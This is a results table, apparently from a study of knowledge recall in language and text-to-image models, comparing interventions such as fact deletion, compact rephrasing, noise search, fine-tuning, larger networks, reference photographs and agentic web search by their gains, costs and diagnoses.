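| Deleting half of a fact collection | Share of the remaining facts | Recall from near zero to 37.46% of the full collection, in a language model | The model never learns the deleted half | Capacity-limited |
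| Compact rephrasing | Share of selected facts | Up to 20 times as many facts, in a language model | Helps only facts that fit the short form | Capacity-limited |
| Searching for starting noise | Access, with some outside information | Raters chose it over fine-tuning by 69% to 16% for the rarest ImageNet objects | Minutes of searching and several photographs; fails for extremely rare concepts | Stored but hard to reach |
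| Fine-tuning on searched prompts | Share, with outside information | 2.8 points for FLUX.2 Klein with 4 billion parameters | Further training; other forms of fine-tuning reduced variety | Spare capacity in that model |
| Larger network | Capacity | 4.4 points on required details, from 4 to 9 billion parameters | More computing power for every picture | Capacity-limited, weakly |
| Reference photographs | Outside information | 16.7 points for SDXL and 6.2 for FLUX.1 dev over a description alone | Somebody must find and check the photographs; some pictures get worse | Either |
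| Web search by an agent | Outside information | About 16 points for Qwen-Image and three for Nano Banana Pro | Extra time, wrong references and harm to prompts that need no search | Either |
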